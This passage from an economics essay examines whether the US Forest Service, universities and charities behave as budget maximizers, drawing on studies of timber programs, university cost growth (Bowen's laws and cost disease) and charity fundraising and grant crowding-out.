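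O'Toole, who did not think that officials were unscrupulous, argued that people whose actions enlarge the budget tend to be promoted, whatever their reasons, and that policies that enlarge it tend to survive. Through this selection effect, an agency could come to behave like a budget maximizer even if every official sincerely believed that cutting timber was good for the forest.

Congress may have been the real source of the pattern, since it wrote the funding rules. Fort complained that O'Toole offered few insights into why it did so. Biber attributes a significant part of the high timber output of the 1980s to pressure from President Reagan and the congressional appropriations committees. Inefficiency is another possible reason for the timber programs' losses. In 1997, 70 percent of national forests failed to cover the costs of their timber programs, and Fretwell (2000), in testimony to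 Congress, considered wasteful management a more likely cause than logging on poor land.

### Two tests on forest plans

If officials mainly wanted larger budgets, their plans for the land should have favored the uses that brought their agency the most money. The economist John Loomis tested this in *Economic Efficiency Analysis, Bureaucrats, and Budgets* (1987), using seven roadless areas in Colorado that two national forest offices had to assess as possible wilderness. The offices made a draft and a final recommendation for each area, fourteen in all. Loomis compared these recommendations with the agency's own figures for the budget it would receive if the area became wilderness and if it did not.

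| | Recommended wilderness | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness would mean a smaller budget | 7 | 4 |
| Wilderness would mean a larger budget | 2 | 1 |

The officials chose the larger budget in six of the fourteen cases, about as often as would be expected by chance. Loomis concluded that there was no strong evidence of budget maximization. Six of the seven areas got the same answer both times, so the sample has fewer than fourteen independent observations. Neither office was a major timber producer, so the result may not hold for forests in Oregon or Washington.

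Sabatier, Loomis and McCarthy (1995) examined four possible influences on the agency's planning decisions: budget maximization, control from above, professional norms and local constituencies. According to Apple, they concluded that local "amenity coalitions", groups that value a forest for things like scenery and recreation, had come to influence planning more than Congress or the agency's national office did. The legal writer Michael Soules, cited in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2005), drew on the same study to suggest that budget motives mattered less than environmental organizations and the tendency to keep things as they were.

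These findings count against O'Toole's claim that the agency had designed its planning process to protect timber sales and the money they brought in, but they don't show that officials were indifferent to money. In *Does the Forest Service Have a Future?* (2000), the forest economist Roger Sedjo observed that forest plans had little connection with the budgets Congress passed. An official who wanted more money therefore had limited reason to seek it through a plan. The Adline Branch staff got more money by changing an estimate after an auction, which neither study would have detected.

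### Why one purpose can crowd out the others

An agency can neglect some of its purposes even if nobody in it wants a larger budget. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how this can happen, using a model of an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They gave the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

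In a simple version of the model, an employee spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ on another, and earns

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β,

where β is a fixed wage and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for an hour on each task. Suppose the employee cares only about the total number of hours worked. Moving an hour from the second task to the first then costs the employee nothing and raises pay by α₁ − α₂. If α₁ is even slightly higher, every hour goes to the first task.

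The employer could raise α₂ to match, but that is expensive if the second task is hard to measure, because the employee's pay would then depend heavily on luck, and an employee who dislikes risk has to be compensated for that. In the model, the cost of this risk is ½rα²σ² for each task, where r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. With r = 1 and a reward α of 10, the cost is 5 if the variance is 0.1 but 200 if the variance is 4. The employer may do best to reward neither task and pay a fixed wage. The employer could also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that they no longer compete for the same person's time.

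Biber applies this reasoning to government agencies, where the rewards are budgets, wider powers or a less hostile reception in Congress. He predicts that an agency will do too little for a purpose that is hard to measure when it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. Timber is easy to measure in board feet, but in the mid-1980s a researcher estimated that properly tracking a single bird species in one national forest could cost over a million dollars a year. An agency can neglect the harder-to-measure purpose even if it fully shares Congress's aims, as long as Congress can't be sure of that and has to judge by results. Biber's prediction covers how an agency divides its effort but not how large a budget it will seek.

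Agencies could try to measure the neglected purposes better, but Biber thinks they often have reasons not to. They can't pay as well as private firms, so they recruit people who believe in a particular mission, and those people have little interest in measuring anything else. The Forest Service, for example, had long hired mainly foresters. When wildlife biologists warned in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, the agency was slow to gather information about the bird.

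Loomis found a similar imbalance in Colorado. One of the two offices developed its own local values for timber and grazing, but valued a day of wilderness recreation at a regional average of $8, even though Colorado studies estimated it at $14 to $22. It also counted the visitors an area could hold instead of the visitors who came, which made wilderness look less valuable because it can hold fewer people. The office corrected that error after reviewers pointed it out. Before the correction, it had understated the benefits of wilderness in three areas by $8.78 million. It still recommended two of the three as wilderness, so biased measurements did not always determine officials' decisions.

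### Where the money went as timber declined

No other purpose brought in money the way timber did. In *Distribution of Timber Sales Receipts Fiscal Years 1992-94* (1995), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced where the $3 billion in timber receipts from 1992 to 1994 went. About $1.6 billion went into accounts for the agency's own work, such as replanting, preparing sales of dead or damaged trees, and roads. Timber buyers supplied another $222 million by building roads. States received $887 million, and the Treasury received $303 million.

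Over the same three years, the agency spent about $1.3 billion preparing and running timber sales. About $530 million of this was for sales of dead or damaged timber, which had their own fund. The remaining $770 million or so was still more than twice what the Treasury received. These are the agency's own figures, and GAO warned that auditors had found its accounts unreliable.

By 2000, according to Sedjo, the timber harvest had fallen to less than a quarter of its late-1980s peak. Courts had interpreted the Endangered Species Act of 1973 more and more strictly, and regulations under the 1976 Act required the agency to maintain viable populations of plants and animals. The retained funds also shrank. The replanting fund took in $275 million in 1993 and had $116 million in spending authority for 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Service Accountability in Administering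 Its Trust Funds*.

The agency could still keep part of its receipts while the harvest fell. In 2007 it kept $316 million of the $448 million it earned from all uses of its land, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors smaller government. So the financial incentive that O'Toole described remained, but it was too weak to sustain the timber program against court rulings and environmental law.

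Firefighting also took money from the other purposes. During the 1990s the agency moved $420 million out of the replanting fund to pay for emergency firefighting, and its parent, the Agriculture Department, had not restored the money when GAO examined the fund. GAO's *Forest Service Reforestation Funding* reports that the fund held about $338 million in September 1995, while planned projects would cost $942 million. Troxel (2013) told the Senate agriculture committee that over the previous two fiscal years the agency had spent $1.4 billion more on fighting fires than Congress had budgeted. To cover such costs it had again taken money from other work, including timber, replanting and the removal of flammable brush and small trees. A bad fire season can force this spending up even when no one seeks a larger budget.

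### Which purposes the agency sought money for

The Forest Service sought money for more than timber, and in its most successful years, its range of purposes helped it get both money and authority. Sedjo cites the political scientist Paul Culhane, who found that timber companies, environmentalists and recreation groups each supported the parts of the budget that served them. Because these groups also opposed one another, the agency could tell any one of them that it had to satisfy the rest, and so kept a good deal of independence.

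However, the agency did not seek money for its purposes in proportion to their value. O'Toole calculated that the six national forests around Yellowstone produced $20 of recreation benefits for every dollar of timber benefits, yet the agency wanted to spend more than $3 on timber there for every dollar on recreation. Timber brought in money that the agency could keep, while recreation brought in very little because visitors paid low fees or none. O'Toole believed that allowing the agency to charge more would change its priorities. He estimated that at about $3 a day per visitor, recreation would earn more than timber in most national forests outside the Pacific Northwest and northern California.

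Sedjo doubted that protecting ecosystems could attract as much money as timber had. Many people support it in principle but rarely see the results, and some environmental groups distrusted the Forest Service too much to want it to have a large budget. He expected the agency to shrink if ecosystem protection became its main purpose.

On this evidence, the agency sought money for many purposes but gave priority to the best-funded one. Adding recreation and wildlife to its legal purposes in 1960 did little to limit logging, because the agency could largely decide how much weight to give them. Wildlife protection limited logging much more once it became a legal requirement that opponents could enforce in court.

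## Universities: raising and spending all they can

Like the Forest Service, universities have several purposes, usually teaching, research and public service. The Forest Service could count the timber it sold, but universities have no comparable measure for most of what they do. *How do Revenue Variations Affect Expenditures Within U.S. Research Universities?*, a study of university accounts, leaves out public service because it is the hardest of the three to define and quantify. Degrees and research grants are easier to count, but the number of degrees doesn't measure how much students learned.

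When people can't observe quality, they look for signs of it, such as spending. Blanchard and Donahue (2020) point out in *The Cost of Public Higher Education in America* that published rankings depend partly on spending per student. A university that found a way to teach equally well for a tenth less could therefore drop in the rankings.

### Bowen's laws

In *The Costs of Higher Education* (1980), the economist and former university president Howard Bowen asked what determines how much a university spends per student. His answer was the amount of money it can raise. He summed up his reasoning in five "laws", which Martin and Hill (2013), in *Measuring Baumol and Bowen Effects in Public Research Universities*, reproduce. In paraphrase, they are:

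1. The main goals of universities are educational excellence, prestige and influence.
2. There is virtually no limit to what a university could spend on educational ends that seem worthwhile.
3. Each university raises all the money it can.
4. Each university spends all it raises.
5. Together, these tendencies lead to ever-increasing expenditure.

The argument depends mostly on the second law. A university could cut a seminar from twelve students to eight, or replace a working laboratory instrument with a better one. Each purchase plausibly helps with teaching or research, so a university seeking excellence always has a good use for another dollar.

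Prestige has no natural limit either, because it depends on rank. Suppose two universities each want 10 percent more money than the other. At any moment, each wants a finite amount, but that amount rises whenever the other gets more money. If both start at 100 and take turns overtaking each other, the first needs 110, the second then needs 121, and after ten moves the leader has 259. The economist Ronald Ehrenberg, whom Kimball quotes in *Cost Escalation in U.S. Higher Education*, compared this competition to an arms race.

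University spending can grow even when no official is greedy. *The Political Economy of Cost Control on a University Campus* (2017), a lecture by former Tufts University president Lawrence Bacow that Harvard University published, describes how ordinary wishes push spending up. Students want more courses to choose from, and faculty are often glad to add them. Both prefer small classes. Students will also ask for another study-abroad program even if the university already has ten.

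No student or parent ever asked Bacow to lower tuition by making classes bigger or facilities simpler. They had little reason to, because most students pay well below the full cost of their education. At Berkeley, for example, educating a student cost about $35,000 a year, while tuition and fees for Californians were $13,518. Bacow tried to restrain costs in every post he held and, by his own account, barely succeeded. A university's spending can therefore keep rising even when the person in charge wants to slow it down.

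According to Kimball, Bowen thought that vanity and the personal ambitions of administrators and professors also drove spending. But his laws could hold without those motives, so evidence that costs follow revenue doesn't show that university leaders are self-serving.

The laws conflict if taken literally. Archibald and Feldman (2006) observed in *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs* that selective universities often have waiting lists, so they could charge more and still fill every place. A university with 1,000 students could raise its price by $5,000 and collect another $5 million. If the increase led 100 of its best applicants to go elsewhere and weaker ones took their places, the university might well prefer to do without the money, though it would gladly accept the same $5 million from a donor.

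Archibald and Feldman therefore suggested a weaker version of the theory, in which universities pursue quality and seek money as long as doing so doesn't damage quality. Such a university is not a budget maximizer, even though it always has a use for more money. The fourth law needs a similar correction. Blanchard and Donahue cite Brinkman (1990), who pointed out that universities would never build up reserves if they spent everything they raised.

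### Baumol's cost disease

Costs can also rise at a university that wants nothing more than it already has. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen (no relation to Howard) explained how in a 1966 book on the performing arts. Baumol's example is a half-hour piece for five horn players, which takes two and a half hours of labor. Playing it faster would save labor but spoil the music. Manufacturers keep finding ways to produce more per hour, so they can raise wages. Orchestras and universities must then raise wages too or lose staff.

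Suppose a factory worker earns 100 a day and makes 10 chairs, so each chair costs 10 in labor. A lecturer also earns 100 a day and teaches 20 students, at a cost of 5 each. If better machines double the factory worker's output to 20 chairs, his pay can double without making chairs more expensive. If the lecturer's pay also doubles but she still teaches 20 students, each student costs 10 instead of 5. Wages growing at 2 percent a year double in 35 years.

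This process is called *cost disease*. A university with cost disease must ask for more money every year just to keep teaching as before, so its requests may look the same as those of a university that wants to do more.

The two theories make different predictions about staffing and timing. Under cost disease, each employee costs more, but the number of employees per student stays roughly constant. If Howard Bowen was right, extra revenue should also buy more employees per student. Under cost disease, university costs, like the prices of services such as dentistry and legal advice, should rise when the pay of educated workers rises across the economy. Under Bowen's theory, they should rise and fall with university revenue.

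### What the long record shows

Howard Bowen rejected cost disease as an explanation because university costs had not risen steadily. Adjusted for inflation, American universities spent about the same per student in 1950 as in the early 1930s. This spending then doubled by 1970, while public funding grew rapidly, and fell slightly during the 1970s.

Archibald and Feldman replied that cost disease could explain the decline in the 1970s. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 3.0 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 1.8 percent a year from 1973 to 1981. Between 1970 and 1982, faculty pay at public four-year institutions fell by almost 25 percent in real terms. The earnings of highly educated men fell by about 20 percent across the economy, so tight university budgets might not explain the fall in faculty pay. Enrollment also shifted toward two-year colleges, which cost less per student.

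The earlier record is harder to reconcile with cost disease. Industrial productivity grew rapidly between 1875 and 1930, so the cost of teaching a student should have risen sharply. Kimball reports that it rose by only 27 percent, compared with 17 percent for commodity prices and 332 percent for income per person. He considers this consistent with Bowen's theory, but only because Bowen made no claim about the years before 1929, so it is weak support for the theory.

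### Comparing universities with dentists

Parts of the record fit each theory, so Archibald and Feldman compared universities with other industries. They used government price indexes for 69 categories of consumer goods and services and divided 1949–50 to 1993–94 into eleven four-year intervals. They then measured how far each category's price changes differed from the changes in university cost per student.

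Of the 20 categories most similar to universities, 18 were services, including dentists, lawyers and hospitals. The probability of getting at least that many by chance was 0.0003. One of the 18 was the list price of higher education itself, but without it the probability is still only about 0.0004. Stockbrokers also employ educated people, but their prices followed a very different path. Computers had made their work much more productive, so this exception also fits cost disease.

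An international comparison by Baumol and Sue Anne Blackman, which Archibald and Feldman cite, supports the same conclusion. Between 1965 and 1988, manufacturing productivity grew 6.2 percent a year in Japan and 2.8 percent in the United States. The cost of higher education grew 5.56 percent a year in Japan and 2.91 percent in the United States.

Archibald and Feldman concluded that cost disease was the main cause of rising university costs. Their test is good evidence that costs in universities and similar services rise and fall together, but weaker evidence about how much of the increase cost disease explains. From 1949–50 to 1995–96, cost per student rose by 171 percent in real terms, while prices in the 20 most similar categories rose by 91 percent on average. Also, when graduates' earnings rise, universities have to pay their staff more, but families also become willing to pay more for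 a degree. Costs would therefore follow the pay of educated workers whether the cause was cost disease or universities spending all they can raise.

### Dividing up the increase

Martin and Hill used data on 137 public research universities to try to measure how much of the change in cost per student each theory explains. They fitted an equation in which the logarithm of cost per student depends on staffing, pay, enrollment and the previous year's revenue, with a separate constant for each university. They then multiplied each factor's estimated effect by how much that factor had changed.

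For example, one more faculty member per 100 students went with a cost about 6.6 percent higher. Between 1987 and 2008, the average number of faculty per 100 students rose from 6.7 to 7.5. With an average cost of $28,578 per student in 1987, the increase in faculty accounts for roughly

0.8 × 0.0663 × $28,578 ≈ $1,500 per student.

The hardest step was dividing up the growth in pay. Changes in staffing accounted for 48 percent of the variation in average salaries, so Martin and Hill attributed that share of the salary increase to universities' own decisions and the other 52 percent to cost disease. They split benefits in nearly the same way.

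Actual cost per student rose by $13,181 from 1987 to 2008. Universities also saved about $4,100 per student, mainly by using cheaper kinds of faculty and fewer clerical and maintenance staff, so Martin and Hill had to explain about $17,300 of increases. The table lists the main items.

| Source of the increase, 1987–2008 | Dollars per student | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, outside share | 2,779 | Cost disease |
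| More staff per student | 3,593 | Bowen's theory |
| Salaries, share linked to staffing | 2,510 | Bowen's theory |
| Higher revenue | 2,355 | Bowen's theory |
| Fewer tenure-track professors per administrator | 955 | Bowen's theory |

In total, Bowen's theory accounted for 55 percent of the increase and cost disease for 16 percent, or $3.40 for every $1. The remaining 29 percent was unexplained. If all growth in pay and benefits counts as cost disease, the ratio falls to $1.30 for every $1. Martin and Hill had no data on the cost of new government regulations, so some of the staff they attributed to universities' own decisions may have been needed to meet legal requirements.

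*Involuntary and Voluntary Cost Increases in Private Research Universities* (Martin and Hill, 2013) used the same method and found a more lopsided result. Outside pressure on pay explained 10 percent of the cost increase from 1987 to 2008, and the universities' own decisions explained 58 percent.

These decisions may have served excellence, since more professors per student can mean smaller classes and more research. But Martin and Hill doubted this was the main explanation. At the public universities, professional staff outside the faculty roughly doubled from 1987 to 2008, while the number of tenure-track professors grew by only a third. They argued that a university that wanted academic excellence would hardly economize on professors. Some of the other staff may still have been useful for teaching. Bacow, for instance, said students who are the first in their families to attend college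 often need more intensive advising.

Blanchard and Donahue studied 153 public research universities from 2001 to 2018 and found support for Bowen's theory but none for cost disease. However, they adjusted their spending trends for inflation with a higher-education price index that includes faculty and staff pay. That index rose 62 percent over the period, while consumer prices rose 42 percent. The adjustment removes much of the wage growth that cost disease would cause, so the trends can't show how much cost disease contributed.

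### Harvard's "free money"

University leaders' own writings sometimes show what they intended, which cost data can't. In *The Rising Cost of Higher Education* (2014), the historian Bruce Kimball traced the behavior Bowen described to Charles Eliot, president of Harvard from 1869 to 1909. Eliot wanted to build up "free money", an endowment (a fund of invested gifts) that the university could spend on any purpose. In 1906 he wrote that the universities with the most free money would inevitably outcompete their rivals.

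Eliot also held that a university should always run a deficit, because a deficit justifies asking for more money. As Kimball notes, this implies that a university's needs are insatiable. By 1920 Harvard had the largest endowment of any American university, although each of the next eight richest had received a bigger single gift than any of Harvard's. Harvard's alumni had organized the first national fundraising campaign by a university. About 75 institutions had begun their own campaigns by February 1920, and about 500 more followed over the next decade.

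Eliot's strategy is unusually direct evidence of resource-seeking, because he wanted the money before he knew what it would pay for. Having several purposes makes such money more useful, since a university can move it to whichever purpose needs it most. But Eliot's stated reason was competition with other universities, and a college that only taught could have reasoned the same way.

An endowment also complicates Bowen's fourth law, that a university spends all it raises, because a university that invests its gifts is saving some of the money to spend later. There is no obvious size at which the fund is large enough. Eliot used a relative standard, writing that Harvard could keep its leading position only if no other American university surpassed it in material resources.

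### What universities cut when money is short

Bowen wrote that when universities lose revenue, they "express keen regret and they protest", but eventually they accept the loss and their costs fall. Bacow likewise thought that when universities had restrained costs, it was almost always because outside limits on revenue had forced them to.

The financial crisis of 2008 tested this prediction. Martin and Hill's figures show that donations to public research universities fell from $3,896 per student in 2008 to $1,225 in 2010, and investment income turned into a loss. Revenue per student, including investments, fell by about 6 percent, but spending per student rose by 1 percent. Universities can use reserves to delay the spending cuts that Bowen expected.

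Staffing did change quickly, and people with the least secure or least senior jobs took most of the cuts. From 2008 to 2010, the number of part-time faculty per student fell by 18 percent a year, and the number of clerical, technical and maintenance staff per student fell by 4 percent a year. Tenure-track professors per student declined by 1.5 percent a year and professional staff outside the faculty by 0.9 percent. But enrollment grew by 2.7 percent a year, so the actual numbers of tenure-track professors and professional staff probably still rose slightly.

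Martin and Hill reported that Bowen's theory explained $3.80 of cost changes in these two years for every $1 that cost disease explained. But universities lowered costs by having fewer staff per student, and Martin and Hill counted that saving as a positive amount because universities had chosen it. Their ratio therefore measures how much universities' decisions changed costs in either direction. If we subtract the saving instead, those decisions raised costs less than cost disease did.

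After 2008, universities reported spending a larger share of their budgets on their main purposes of teaching, research and public service. At public universities, that share rose from 48 to 55 percent within two years, and private universities reported a similar shift. Staff cuts explained less than a third of the shift away from overhead, and Martin and Hill suspected that universities had partly relabeled their spending rather than moved it.

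Changes in state funding provide a test over a longer period. Between 2001 and 2017, state appropriations to the public research universities in Blanchard and Donahue's sample fell 35 percent per student, while revenue from tuition and fees rose 38 percent. The next table shows how spending changed from 2001 to 2018, adjusted for prices in higher education.

| Spending per student | Change, 2001–2018 |
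|---|---|
| Student services, such as admissions and student activities | +31% |
| General administration and operations | +22% |
| Academic support, such as libraries and technology | +13% |
| Instruction | +3% |
| Public service | −7% |
| Research | −10% |

Total revenue per student still grew by about 8 percent, so the universities mainly changed who paid them. As more of their money came from students and less from state governments, spending on student services grew fastest, while research and public service received a smaller share.

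*How do Revenue Variations Affect Expenditures Within U.S. Research Universities?* found a related pattern at 96 universities between 1984–85 and 2007–08. Public universities spent a large share of tuition revenue on instruction. Private universities put money from many sources into research and into merit aid, which is financial help to attract high-achieving students. The split between research and instruction spending is uncertain because the same professors do both, and universities have to divide their time between the two in the accounts.

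The change in who was paying fits these priorities better than ease of measurement does. Tuition was replacing state money, and students had more direct use for advisers and activities than for research. Biber's account of public agencies implies that public service would suffer, because its results are so hard to measure. But research lost even more at the public universities, even though universities can count it in grants and publications.

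## Charities: when they stop raising money

Howard Bowen thought a university raises all the money it can. Charities that ask the public for gifts face a more visible choice about how much to raise, because letters, phone calls and gala dinners all cost money. The first appeals go to the most willing donors and bring in many times their cost, while later ones bring in less. Where a charity stops asking is therefore evidence about what it wants.

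### The last fundraising dollar

Steinberg (1986), in *The Revealed Objective Functions of Nonprofit Firms*, turned this idea into a test. He estimated how much charities received in return for the last dollar they spent on fundraising. Brooks (2005), in *What Do Nonprofit Organizations Seek?*, sets out the reasoning in a few equations. Suppose a charity spends F on fundraising, receives gifts of D(F), and has other income X, such as fees. Its total revenue is D(F) + X, and it has D(F) + X − F left for services. If it puts a weight of α on money for services and 1 − α on total revenue, it seeks the largest value of

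α[D(F) + X − F] + (1 − α)[D(F) + X].

Let D′ be the amount that one more dollar of fundraising brings in. That dollar changes the first bracket by D′ − 1 and the second by D′. The charity should stop when the weighted sum of the two changes is zero, which happens when D′ = α.

A service maximizer (α = 1) therefore stops when the last dollar spent on fundraising brings in exactly one dollar. A budget maximizer (α = 0) continues until the last dollar brings in nothing, and a charity that cares about both stops in between. If the last dollar brings in more than one dollar, the charity has stopped too early for either aim.

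For example, suppose that a charity that spends F thousand dollars on fundraising receives 3F − F²/100 thousand dollars in gifts. The last dollar it spends on fundraising then brings in 3 − F/50 dollars.

| Charity | Spent on fundraising | Gifts | Left for services | Return on the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 50 | 125 | 75 | $2 |
| Service maximizer | 100 | 200 | 100 | $1 |
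| Budget maximizer | 150 | 225 | 75 | $0 |

The budget maximizer raises the most money but spends so much on fundraising that it has no more left for services than the charity that stopped at 50.

### What the test found

Steinberg used data from four American metropolitan areas in the mid-1970s. He concluded that welfare, education and arts charities were service maximizers and that health charities were budget maximizers. He could not determine the aim of research organizations.

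Brooks repeated the test with the 2001 tax returns of 189,881 American nonprofits. He estimated how much more income from gifts and grants was associated with each extra dollar spent on fundraising, adjusting for state and for spending on services.

| Sector | Aim according to Steinberg | Return on the last dollar according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | Services | $1.85 |
| Education | Services | $1.32 |
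| Health | Total budget | $2.61 |
| Social welfare | Services | $0.03 |

Across all the nonprofits, the return was $2.91. Brooks thought the best explanation was that most charities aim to provide as much service as they can but do too little fundraising to achieve that. They might consider heavy fundraising incompatible with their mission, or fear that donors would think it wasteful.

The two studies disagree about health and social welfare. Brooks suggested that charities' behavior may differ between places or may have changed in the 25 years between the two data sets. His figure for social welfare is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is what the model predicts for a budget maximizer. But he pointed out that these charities may be bad at fundraising, or may be spending now to attract gifts in later years. His data also combined government grants with private gifts. Social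 welfare organizations got about half their revenue from government, and letters to donors would do little to increase that half.

The other figures are uncertain too. A famous hospital may have a large fundraising office and also receive many gifts it would have gotten anyway, which would make fundraising look more productive than it is. The overall return of $2.91 is higher than the return in any single sector, so differences between types of charity probably affected it. When Brooks analyzed arts organizations again with more detailed accounts from 2000, the return was $1.05, close to what a service maximizer would have. Many charities also report their fundraising costs inaccurately, and about 70 percent of nonprofits don't file these tax returns.

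### Two reasons to stop early

A charity may stop fundraising early because it has enough money for its plans. Andreoni and Payne (2010), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, attribute this idea to the economist Burton Weisbrod, who thought that charities satisfice, meaning they set a fundraising goal and stop when they reach it. Managers have little personal reason to raise more, because the law forbids them to keep any surplus and they may see fundraising as a "necessary evil" that takes time and money away from the charity's work. In the paper's example, a charity that needs 75 for its services stops after spending 50 on fundraising.

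A charity that wants as much money as possible for services might stop at the same point, because it would lose donors if it went further. Rating agencies judge charities partly by how much they raise per dollar spent on fundraising. According to Andreoni and Payne, one agency, Charity Navigator, considered $2.50 to $7 acceptable, depending on the type of charity. This standard applies to the average return on all fundraising spending, not the return on the last dollar. The service maximizer in the example spends 100 to raise 200, an average of $2 per dollar. To reach $2.50, it would have to cut its fundraising spending to 50.

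The two charities would respond differently if each received a government grant of 39. The charity with a target of 75 would then need only 36 from donors after fundraising costs, which it could get by spending 20 and raising 56. Its fundraising spending would fall by 30 and its gifts by 69. The charity worried about its rating would still want more money for services, so it would have no reason to cut its fundraising.

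### What charities do after a government grant

American charities cut their fundraising when they receive grants. Andreoni and Payne (2003), in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, first showed this for arts and social service organizations. They estimated that a $1,000 grant reduced fundraising spending by $265 in the arts and $54 in social services.

In their 2010 study, Andreoni and Payne asked how much of the fall in private gifts after a grant results from this cut in fundraising. The older explanation was that donors give less because they feel they have already contributed through their taxes. To separate the two effects, Andreoni and Payne used the tax returns of 8,062 charities from 1985 to 2002, most of them in social services, housing and related fields.

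Simply comparing government grants with private gifts would be misleading because some events, such as a hurricane, increase both. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked at changes in grants that accompanied changes in the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should not affect donors directly. For fundraising, they used changes in a charity's debts and in its rent and utility costs, which managers notice but donors rarely do.

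They estimated that a $1,000 grant had the following effects:

- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising. Each of those dollars would have brought in more than $5, so the charity lost $772 in gifts.
- Donors gave $45 more than they would have if only the fundraising had changed, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality.
- Gifts therefore fell by $727 in total.

The cut in fundraising accounts for the entire fall in gifts. Adding or removing some types of charity changes the results considerably, but in almost every version, reduced fundraising accounts for most of the fall. If charities report only part of their fundraising costs, the true return is lower than $5, but even if they report only half, it is well above the $1 at which a service maximizer would stop fundraising.

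After the $1,000 grant, the charity has lost $727 in gifts and saved $137 on fundraising, so it is $410 better off. A charity with a fixed target would have cut its fundraising until it was no better off. A service maximizer or a budget maximizer would have kept up its fundraising and gained the full $1,000, assuming donors did not react. The actual figure lies between these cases, perhaps because some charities have fixed targets and others do not, or because managers always welcome more money but find fundraising less worthwhile once they have a grant.

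### Canada and the British lottery

The results from Canada are similar but less certain. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, used up to 15 years of government filings from more than 12,000 Canadian charities. They found that private giving fell by 83 to 98 cents for each dollar of government grants, and they attributed most of the fall to reduced fundraising. They also found that an extra dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.

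That conclusion depends on how much charities cut their fundraising, which was the hardest quantity to estimate. The four estimates ranged from 2 to 22 cents per dollar of grants, and Andreoni and Payne used 22 cents, the most statistically reliable. If each dollar of fundraising brings in about $5 in gifts, a 22-cent cut would explain the whole fall in gifts. A 10-cent cut, another of the estimates, would explain only about 50 cents of the fall per dollar of grants. An earlier version of the study, Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* (2011), attributed 80 percent of the fall to reduced fundraising. Andreoni's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (2019) puts the Canadian share at 64 percent.

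British charities responded differently to grants from the National Lottery. In *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) studied 5,071 applications to a program for projects costing at least £60,000. They compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision, then repeated the comparison for applicants with similar scores, where the committee could have decided either way.

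Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, including the grant itself, by just over 20 percent on average. The effect was strongest among charities with incomes below £1 million. For charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each pound of the grant added about £1 to total income over roughly five years, so their income from other sources did not fall. For charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, each pound added about £1.64, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out £1. In the American study, a dollar of grants added only about 27 cents to total income, because gifts fell by 73 cents.

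The results may differ because most of the British charities wanted the grant for a new activity. A grant that pays for existing services brings a charity closer to its target, but a grant for a new advice center also increases the amount it needs. All the charities in the comparison had applied to the program, so the sample may overrepresent charities that wanted to expand. The study measured total income, not fundraising, so we don't know whether the winners worked harder to attract donors or donors and other funders gave more on their own.

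Some evidence also suggests that winning a grant helped charities survive. Successful applicants were less likely to stop reporting their income, and charities that stop reporting may have closed. If so, a list of surviving charities overrepresents those that received money for expansion.

### Yearly campaigns and capital campaigns

Andreoni (2019) distinguishes two types of fundraising. *Continuing campaigns* pay for a charity's ongoing work. Most charities set a goal for the year and more or less stop when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. *Capital campaigns* usually pay for an expansion, such as a new building.

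A capital campaign, unlike a yearly appeal, can fail because donors expect it to fail. If a hospital wing costs $10 million, a gift of $50,000 achieves nothing unless others give the rest, so donors who doubt that they will may all keep their money. Fundraisers therefore often obtain about 30 percent of the total from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. A government grant can serve the same purpose, and may then increase private gifts instead of replacing them.

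A capital campaign can also have a target, the cost of the wing. But the new wing needs nurses and heating, so the hospital's yearly target rises once the wing opens, say from $2 million to $3 million. The hospital can stop each yearly campaign as soon as it has raised enough and still grow whenever it completes another building. So evidence that charities stop early in an ordinary year doesn't show that they have a maximum size in mind.

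### Turning money away

Charities sometimes refuse money directly, whereas J. Edgar Hoover's FBI refused new work that would have brought it in. The best-known case followed the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004, when the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) soon asked the public to stop giving for its tsunami work. MSF Hong Kong (2005) announced the decision on January 5, when MSF's branches worldwide had raised more than €41 million. *TSUNAMI IMPACT* (Godoy, 2005) reported that MSF estimated it already had more money than it could use in the affected areas.

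MSF still asked for money for its other work. The Hong Kong branch asked people to give to its worldwide relief fund instead. *Tsunami of aid* (Sibbald, 2005) reports that MSF in Canada needed only $400,000 for its tsunami work and had raised it by January 4. It then asked donors to redirect their gifts to its emergency fund. Ninety percent agreed, and the fund gained about $4.9 million.

Donors elsewhere were just as willing to have their gifts redirected. The news site Expatica reported that MSF had returned less than 1 percent of the money it collected. In France, it had refunded two gifts of €30 out of a total of €9.1 million. MSF hoped to use the redirected money in places such as Darfur, Niger and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

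MSF's tsunami goal was satiable, and MSF stopped raising money for it once it had enough. But it could still use more money for its work in many other emergencies. A charity that existed only to help tsunami victims would have had to stop fundraising or find more to do. MSF resembles the agent in the earlier example, which has one target and one open-ended goal and keeps seeking resources after it meets the target. MSF arguably has a single purpose, medical relief, which it pursues in many places, but even then, meeting one need did not limit how much money it could use.

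The decision still carried a risk, since donors could have asked for their money back. But in its March newsletter, Médecins Sans Frontières (2005) called the decision wise and necessary, and wrote that it had strengthened the trust between the organization and its donors. A charity that cared only about its future income might therefore have done the same.

Other charities set looser limits. The American Red Cross said it would stop raising money for tsunami relief at $400 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough*. It had raised about $150 million by then, so the limit had no immediate effect. Marty Evans, the Red Cross's president, said it did not want to accept more than it could manage effectively.

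### Planning to close

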